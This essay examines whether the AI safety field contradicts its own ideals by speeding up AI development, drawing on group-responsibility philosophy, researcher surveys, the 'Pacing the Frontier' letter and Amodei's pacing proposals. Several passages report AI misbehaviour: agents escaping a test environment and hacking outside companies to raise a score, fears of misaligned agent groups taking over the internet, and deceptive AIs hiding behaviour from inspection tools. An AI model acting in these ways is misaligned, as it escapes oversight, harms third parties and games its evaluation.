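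Both men made their estimates for ChatGPT within months of its launch. AI spending has since grown so much that Anthropic's future leases alone are comparable with that 2023 total, which suggests that the two men may have underestimated the launch's effect. But later models would have attracted much of that money anyway, because they can do far more than ChatGPT could in 2022.

The scaling laws and GPT-3 are the best-supported case of acceleration, because safety researchers led much of the work and rivals held back until OpenAI had shown what it could do. Yudkowsky's introductions are the next best supported. How they contributed is clear, but it is doubtful that things would have gone differently without them. Human feedback probably had a smaller effect, because companies had good reasons to develop it themselves. The evidence is weakest for warnings, apart from their effect on a few founders.

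Even the best case doesn't show that the movement did more harm than good. Suppose each extra year of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and early safety work has reduced it by 3. The movement then did more harm than good only if it brought AGI forward by more than a year and a half. Habryka's 16 weeks would add about 0.6 points of risk, leaving a net reduction of about 2.4. Three years would add 6 points, twice the reduction from early safety work. Nobody knows the true figures, and the value of the early work can still change because it depends on whether that work helps anyone control the much stronger systems the labs are now building.

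## Can a divided field contradict its own ideals?

A company can contradict its own ideals, but AI safety as a whole mostly can't, because it isn't organised to hold a single view. The campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence and the engineers who train frontier models are often different people, who may work against each other without any of them being inconsistent.

Defenders of the field can therefore ask who is supposed to have contradicted themselves. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, says that outsiders tend to see two sides when there is actually "a range of competing voices and ideologies". Some insiders doubt that they belong to one movement. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI. She told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that people might think she and Anthropic's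 safety staff were both talking about AI safety, "but I think no, we're not".

### Why only agents have to be consistent

Fraser gives the philosophical version of this objection. She imagines John, who adopts a standard rule for revising his beliefs when he gets new evidence. The rule makes him so nervous that he can no longer follow it. John is irrational because he has adopted an aim and damaged his own ability to achieve it. He would have an excuse only if he did the damage to serve another aim.

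Unlike John, a society doesn't usually adopt its norms in order to achieve something. Defining a society's "aims" as whatever it normally produces makes the contradiction disappear. A car engine, for example, normally produces heat and also contains a cooling system that reduces it, but we don't call the engine incoherent.

Fraser borrows an example from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit to show that some groups do have to be consistent. In it, a government asks three experts about global warming. They vote on whether carbon emissions exceed 6,500 million metric tons a year, whether emissions above that level would warm the world by at least 1.5°C over three decades, and whether that much warming will happen.

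| | Emissions exceed the level | If they do, the warming will follow | The warming will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each expert is consistent. Expert 2 accepts the emissions figure but not the link to warming, and Expert 3 accepts the link but not the figure, so both can reject the conclusion. But the panel has voted two to one for each premise and two to one against the conclusion that follows from them. Fraser thinks the panel is at fault, since it has to advise a government and its advice contradicts itself.

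Fraser sees nothing wrong if a pollster asks the public the same questions and gets the same pattern of answers. The people polled never agreed to reach a view together, so only each person's own opinions have to be consistent.

The same pattern can easily arise over AI. Suppose three people vote on three claims: the next model would be dangerous, nobody should build a dangerous model, and nobody should build the next model. A campaigner accepts all three. A lab researcher agrees that the model would be dangerous but thinks a careful lab should build it before a careless one does. A sceptic agrees that nobody should build a dangerous model but thinks this one would be safe. The majority therefore accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which follows from them.

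If three directors of a lab hold opinions that are inconsistent when combined, the lab has a problem. But if the three just happen to work on AI, an outsider who combines their opinions will find a contradiction that none of them holds.

### What makes a group an agent?

Fraser thinks the panel is plausibly an agent because its members intend to take part together in a substantial project, guiding the government's climate policy. She thinks whole societies are more like ecosystems than like people, companies or clubs.

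A group agent also needs a way to reach decisions that its members accept as the group's own. The climate panel could agree to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. It would then advise the government to expect the warming, although two of its three members don't expect it. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* takes such cases as strong evidence that group agents exist, because a group can believe or decide something that none of its members does.

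*Responsibility Incorporated*, by Pettit, sets three conditions that a group agent must meet before it can be blamed. It must face a significant choice, be able to recognise the relative value of its options, and be able to choose on that basis. Businesses, universities and churches routinely meet these conditions. Blaming an organisation is different from blaming its members, because each member may have an excuse that the organisation lacks. In the invented lab, every director can truthfully say that he voted consistently, but the lab still has to explain why it is building a model it considers too dangerous to build.

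Some philosophers disagree and hold that only individual people can be morally responsible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains. A critic who agrees with them would have to direct every charge at particular executives and directors. But companies sign contracts, publish policies in their own names and expect others to rely on them, so it is hard to see why they should not be held to what they say.

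### Companies, foundations, movements and fields

A frontier lab passes the test easily. Anthropic has a board, a chief executive and a written safety policy that it can amend by a set procedure. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that companies are agents others can converse with, and so are fit to be held responsible. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave reasons as a company, and critics could check them against its earlier reasons. Disagreement among its staff is no defence, because its leaders' job is to settle it.

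A foundation passes too, although it is freer to support people who disagree with each other. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, chose to fund OpenAI and explained why. It could fund a lab's safety work and a campaign against that lab without contradiction, much as a careful investor buys shares in rival companies. But a foundation has one budget and, in principle, one set of aims. If one of its grants undoes the good of another, it can't excuse this by saying that different people received the money.

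Effective altruism as a movement probably can't contradict its own ideals. Its members share the aim of doing the most good, but that aim doesn't settle whether to join Anthropic or protest outside it, and nobody can decide for all of them. Organisations within the movement, such as 80,000 Hours, do make decisions and are accountable for them.

The research field is even less like a single agent. It includes lab employees, academics who have never met them and campaigners who want the labs shut. Parts of it can still act together for a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a joint document by researchers from around the world, who would be at fault if its recommendations contradicted each other. It reports a high level of agreement on what to study, but the researchers had set out to record points of agreement, so it gives little evidence of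 how divided the rest of the field is.

### How much do safety researchers agree on?

A group can share ideals even if it isn't an agent, and a critic who wants to judge AI safety by its own norms needs to know which ideals its members share. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), everyone claims to support AI safety, but people mean different things by it.

The best recent figures on the views of the field's leaders come from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a survey of people attending the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. It reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, but individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

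They were also divided about what to do. People who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing AI systems from seizing power, while people who expected it later tended to want fewer. Some attendees wrote in memos that alignment might be solvable, while others wrote that current models were already misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in stronger ones. They also disagreed about whether getting AI to do the alignment research is a strategy or just a hope.

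There was more agreement on other points. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The memos also showed wide agreement that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight and stronger governance.

The survey probably understates the field's divisions. One critic estimated that the circle the organisers invited represents only about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed five groups outside it, including the Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers and a group around Anthropic that is more favourable to racing. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented.

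Polls by the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) found further splits. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports the views of a panel of 14 researchers and 1,444 votes from a wider community across 15 questions. In the community vote, 84% thought deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their inner workings, while the panel was almost evenly divided. The two groups also leaned in opposite directions on whether, at the margin, preventing suffering on a vast scale matters more than preventing extinction. This is partly because CaML chose an unusual panel, about half of whom work mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.

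Safety researchers look more united when compared with other AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and asked whether they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". But only about 9% of the sample, at most ten people, worked on safety, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

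People with opposite views on AI risk may still want the same things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments by guests on a popular podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and judged that 82% contradicted each other. The speakers disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Most of the guests weren't safety researchers, so these results are only indirect evidence about the field.

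Interviews suggest that views also vary with where people work. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews, researchers at frontier labs regularly discussed AI that improves itself, while academics were sceptical. Both groups still regarded automating AI research as a high-priority risk because it could make other risks arrive faster. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews in 2024, had already concluded that the field was more split than outsiders might think.

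The field therefore seems to share an aim, preventing a catastrophe, and perhaps a preference for going more slowly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted an international agreement was feasible. But the field doesn't share a rule against building frontier AI. A critic can ask whether Anthropic's work serves the shared aim, but can't accuse the field of breaking a rule that a large part of it never accepted.

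*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, makes a similar point from inside the field. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make AI go well even if the race continues. The post argues that the plans aren't opposed, because supporters of both want the same outcome and can back each other's work as insurance. One reader objected that people who have given up on stopping the race have a reason to want their own side to go faster. If they act on that reason, Plan 2 makes Plan 1 harder, even though everyone means well.

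### Responsibility without a group agent

A group can be responsible for harm even if it isn't an agent. Fraser describes a remote mountain that many people climb. They rarely meet and don't coordinate, and no single climber does noticeable damage, but together they have eroded the paths. She concludes that the climbers are collectively responsible for the erosion.

The people who sped up AI may be in a similar position. Each paper, investment or job at a lab may have made little difference, but together they helped start a race. Holding these people responsible for the race doesn't require showing that they formed a single agent, or even that they agreed about anything.

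This reply preserves the charge that the field did harm, but not the charge that it contradicted its own ideals, because the climbers damaged something valuable whatever their ideals were. It also doesn't apply to everyone in AI safety, since someone who only ever campaigned for a ban didn't contribute to the harm. Some people also contributed much more than others. The small team that scaled up GPT-3 did far more to speed up AI than a student who wrote a paper on alignment, so sharing the blame equally would be unfair to the student.

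It is also less obvious what a responsible group should do when it can't make decisions. Some philosophers say each member then has a duty to help the others coordinate. A climber who can't repair the mountain alone can still join others in asking for a limit on visitors. By this standard, the AI company employees who signed July's letter supporting tools to slow development fulfilled part of this duty.

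### Funders, job boards and forums

A field too loosely organized to be an agent can still have norms, and its shared institutions are a good place to look for them. For Stahl, a norm depends on people accepting criticism from one another, which they can do without a board or a vote.

The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board passes this test. Barnes kept some OpenAI jobs on the board, but he treated his critics as entitled to an explanation. Both sides assumed that a job board for doing good shouldn't help make AI more dangerous.

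LessWrong is a harder case. Elmore and Shapira complained that the forum had done too little to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even though Yudkowsky had founded the site. By Shapira's account, the LessWrong team replied that the book was great, but that the site was a neutral place for new ideas and promoting books wasn't its job. That is a reasonable rule for a forum, and it means critics can hold LessWrong to standards of open debate but can't assume it has adopted the aims of its most famous writer.

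Training programmes deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. One respondent to the summit survey wrote that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", and thought this was fine but not enough. If a fellowship raises money to reduce the danger from AI and most of its graduates then join companies racing to develop AI, a critic can compare its stated purpose with what the graduates do there. This criticism is more precise than accusing the whole field, and the fellowship can answer it by publishing the results.

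### Naming individuals

Critics can also avoid the objection by directing the charge at the many people who have been on both sides. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Greg Brockman reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group before he co-founded OpenAI. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and Anthropic trustee, now heads safety at the US government's AI centre.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts the complaint that some of the leading signatories of the 2023 public letters on AI risk ran the companies that could have paused. The complaint conflates two letters. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority". Signing it is hard to reconcile with neglecting safety, but the statement didn't ask anyone to pause.

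Musk signed the other letter, which in March 2023 called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI. It had no such system yet, so he hadn't strictly violated the letter's terms. But starting another competitor before the six months were up undermined the letter's purpose. Critics can ask him to explain this without first deciding whether the field is a group agent.

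Elmore goes much further and names people who have simply taken jobs at labs. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira. Working there contradicts a person's concern for safety only if they accept her view of Anthropic, and most people who work there presumably don't. She also speculated about their motives, including their hopes for their shares, and Shapira pushed back. Such motives are possible, but a critic who can only guess at them is better off comparing what someone has said with what they have done.

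People can also change their minds without contradicting themselves. Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence around 1999 and now wants to prevent it. He may bear some responsibility for what he encouraged earlier, but it would be odd to call him inconsistent for acting on his present beliefs.

Criticizing named people also departs from what Stahl calls social critique, which is about practices. Musk's conduct in 2023 may show only what Musk is like. If people keep leaving one lab to found a safer competitor, that is better evidence of a problem in the practice.

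### Who counts when there is credit or blame?

Critics can produce a contradiction in almost any large movement by taking the strictest ideal from one faction and the worst conduct from another. If a campaigner says that any further progress towards superintelligence is intolerable and Anthropic releases a stronger model, the two conflict, but neither has broken its own rule. Torres risks this mistake by describing what "the doomers" did, because the word covers both Anthropic's founders and people who want to close Anthropic down. A fair critic should be able to name one person or organisation that held the ideal and also acted against it.

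Defenders may be tempted by the opposite trick, treating the field as one movement when it deserves praise and as a set of unconnected people when it deserves blame. There isn't enough evidence to say how common this is. A commenter on the summit survey objected that organisers of such events invite people who mostly agree, give them memos to read, poll them, and then announce what the field's leaders think. The survey's organiser replied that the main lesson was how widely the leaders' views ranged. This reply was not an attempt to avoid blame, since nobody had accused the field of causing a race.

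Politics gives a better example of unity. In late 2025 Leading the Future, a well-funded political group, was pressing for a federal law to override stricter state rules on AI. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* relays a New York Times report that AI safety activists, donors loosely tied to EA and Anthropic employees of all ranks had been discussing how to oppose it. A new network of political groups planned to raise about $50 million for candidates who favour regulation.

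People who plan a campaign together can't later deny any connection to one another, but they share responsibility only for the campaign. An activist who helped elect a senator isn't responsible for how Anthropic trains its models, unless the campaign also protected Anthropic from rules it would otherwise have faced.

The same boundary should apply to credit and blame. If effective altruists count the safety researchers they sent to Anthropic as an achievement, they also have to accept blame for the more capable models those researchers helped the company sell.

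## When conduct and ideals conflict, which should change?

A lab whose conduct conflicts with its ideals can change either one. Stahl points out that exposing the conflict doesn't settle which it should change. He adds that some practices are better than what their own members believe. OpenAI promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish, then held back GPT-2 for months in 2019 because people might misuse it. Anyone who thinks dangerous models should stay private will say that the ideal of openness had to change.

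An organisation whose conduct conflicts with its ideals can change its conduct, lower its ideals, or try to change the conditions that make those ideals so hard to meet. The labs have done some of each, but since July 2026 their leaders have increasingly argued for changing the conditions.

### Changing the conduct

A frontier lab could stop training models, slow down, or leave the frontier and work on models that others have surpassed. A company behind the frontier could still sell useful products and study alignment, though not on the strongest models.

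So far the leading labs have only slowed down, and only briefly. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved, Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

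Stopping would be the surest way to end the contradiction, but it might not reduce the danger if a less careful lab took the lead.

### When is lowering an ideal a way of learning?

Anthropic lowered an ideal when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI may have done so when it deleted the word "safely" from its mission. Such revisions are not always evasive, because people who try to follow a rule learn things about it that they could not have known beforehand. Jaeggi would expect the new rule to keep something of the old one and reflect what went wrong.

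Someone who changes a rule because he has learned from its failure can usually name the evidence he lacked when he adopted it, and his new rule will still protect what the old one was meant to protect. If he is evading the rule, he tends to drop it quietly, just before he would have to sacrifice something to follow it, and to give up more of it than the evidence justifies. It also helps to ask whether he would accept the same explanation from a rival.

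By these standards, Anthropic's revision partly counts as learning. The company announced it, and experience had shown that its thresholds were ambiguous. But the ambiguity justified writing clearer thresholds, not dropping the pause, and the fear of falling behind was not new.

OpenAI's deletion is harder to defend as learning, because it is difficult to think of a discovery about safety that would show the word was a mistake. But OpenAI still has enforceable safety duties, so it may have weakened its wording more than its ideal.

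### The employees' letter

If a lab can't live up to its ideal because its rivals don't accept the same burden, it can ask for rules that bind them all. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. A lab can improve its own safety techniques and risk measurements, but restraint across the industry requires rivals or governments to cooperate.

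On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score, according to Axios.

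Reports of the number of signatories differ because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave 1,134 on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduced that day's list, which had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day, and Willison (2026) gave it as 1,324 on 2 August.

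Support varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count from the first evening, when signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Most employees had not signed by then, even at Anthropic, though some may not have seen the letter. Senior people were well represented, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

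OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy because its only request was to the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one was willing to stop alone, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Soares thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it immediately. He added that its engineers would look bad if they began by praising the better commutes it might bring.

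Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording but thought the vagueness was worth it to get more signatures. He is probably right that it helped. But the letter is much better evidence that insiders want a way to slow down than that they would accept what they would lose by using it.

### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

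He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to allow this regardless of what its rivals did. Labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

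According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest international agreement to reach. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

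In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" meant or how it would work. Amodei published a partial answer on 30 November, in an outline for a US law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic had already taken some steps in the same direction.

| Proposed rule | What companies would have to do | What Anthropic does already |
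|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing and audits | Submit to government or licensed testers, with power to block releases and training | Lets METR assess its models and safety practices |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
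| Speed limit | Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | Hold back models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities | Has delayed one training run and paused the general release of new frontier models |

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. That is a change from 2025, when he wrote that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency.

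Competition with China limits how long the plan can delay developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese developers, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and half of that lead if each day of waiting delayed the next model by a day. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models, but delays over several models would add up.

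Rival executives supported Amodei in September, Musk within an hour, Altman within three, and Hassabis that evening. ABC News reports that Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

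These statements have had little effect in Washington. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. Prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

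### Too much regulation or too little?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks uses it to mean that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. He called the compliance costs of Amodei's plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

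The point about small models is weak if the law covers only companies near the frontier. A new company trying to reach the frontier would face the costs, but it would already need enough money to train a frontier model. The speed limit would also restrict whoever had the strongest model and give the companies behind it time to catch up, which makes it an odd request from a market leader trying to protect its lead. Sacks has a better case against Amodei's call for tighter export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But those controls could be good for everyone even if Anthropic profited from them.

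In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI halted its most important training for eleven days that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model. By his own test, these steps should have made him somewhat less suspicious, but he repeated the charge on the day Anthropic's delay became public.

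Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts warned his law would still allow dangerous progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place.

Some campaigners say the labs should stop without waiting for any law. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that it stop immediately. A year later, the White House's science adviser made a similar point from the opposite side of the debate. He told the labs they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026).

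### Can a lab race and still ask for a speed limit?

Suppose a woman supports a higher tax to pay for flood defences but doesn't send the government extra money herself. Her position is consistent, because her money alone would build very little and she is willing to pay once everyone has to. A lab that wants a law to slow the whole industry can give much the same reason for not slowing down alone, especially if its rivals would not slow down with it.

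But the woman is only failing to help, whereas a lab that trains a stronger model may be adding to the danger. A closer comparison is a factory owner who supports a ban on dumping waste in a river but keeps dumping until it passes. He is also consistent if his competitors would otherwise take his customers and dump just as much. The people downstream can still demand more of him than consistency, and the more of them the waste might kill, the weaker his excuse becomes. Some of Anthropic's staff fear that AI could kill everyone, so a critic can accept that the company is consistent and still think it should stop training stronger models.

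The factory owner's sincerity would be in doubt if he fought the ban once it was drafted, or refused precautions that cost him little. Anthropic's record on the first point is mixed, because it worked to weaken California's SB 1047 before giving the amended bill cautious support. Its record on the second looks better, because it gave evaluators access before any law required it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everybody. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of commercial pressure, which seems likely. Amodei says even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Anthropic is still doing more than most people do for a rule they support before it applies to everybody, since most people who favour a tax don't pay even a fifth of it in advance.

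Anthropic could do more at little risk by making a conditional promise. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, asked the company to promise to stop if the other leading companies did. Amodei considers a full pause undesirable, so he could hardly promise that, but Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Anthropic would lose nothing if they refused. If they accepted, the industry would have much of the speed limit without waiting for Congress. Competition law might complicate such an offer, but the labs could ask the government for permission to make it.

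### Hypocrisy and error

Critics sometimes call the labs hypocrites when the labs may only have been wrong. A hypocrite pretends to hold a standard, or applies it to others while excusing himself. Someone who founded a lab in the honest belief that it would calm the race, but sped it up instead, made a mistake.

Neither fault makes a lab's warnings false. Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". A doctor who smokes is still right that smoking causes cancer, and a lab that builds dangerous AI can be right about the danger.

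What people do can still be evidence of what they believe. If every lung specialist smoked, patients might reasonably wonder whether they believed their own advice. Sceptics can ask whether people who expected extinction would race towards it. But lab employees may believe the warnings and carry on because they think a rival would do worse, or because the job pays well. Much of the evidence that AI is dangerous also doesn't depend on their sincerity. Yoshua Bengio gives similar warnings without running a frontier lab, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems regardless of what anyone at OpenAI believed.

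Philosophers also ask whether a hypocrite has the standing to blame, meaning the right to blame others for something he does himself. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct. In his view, a hypocrite who refuses to do so treats himself as exempt and denies that he and the people he blames are equals. Macalester Bell disagrees, arguing that a hypocrite's blame can be accurate and useful, so we can criticise his hypocrisy without dismissing his complaint.

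G. A. Cohen described another way to lose standing to condemn something, which is to share responsibility for it. If Anthropic helped speed up the race, OpenAI can point that out when Anthropic complains about racing. That might embarrass Anthropic, but it wouldn't answer a member of the public who made the same complaint.

The standing objection also applies only to blame. Amodei is not exempting himself when he proposes a law that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. In his September essay, he also said that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every lab should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. That is close to the self-examination Wallace asks for.

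A lab's inconsistency matters more when it makes promises than when it issues warnings. Outsiders can check a warning against evidence from other sources, but to judge a promise they have to rely mainly on the lab's record. Amodei may mean it when he says that Anthropic would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely, but the company has already withdrawn one promise to stop. People have good reason to discount the new one until a law or an outside evaluator can hold Anthropic to it.
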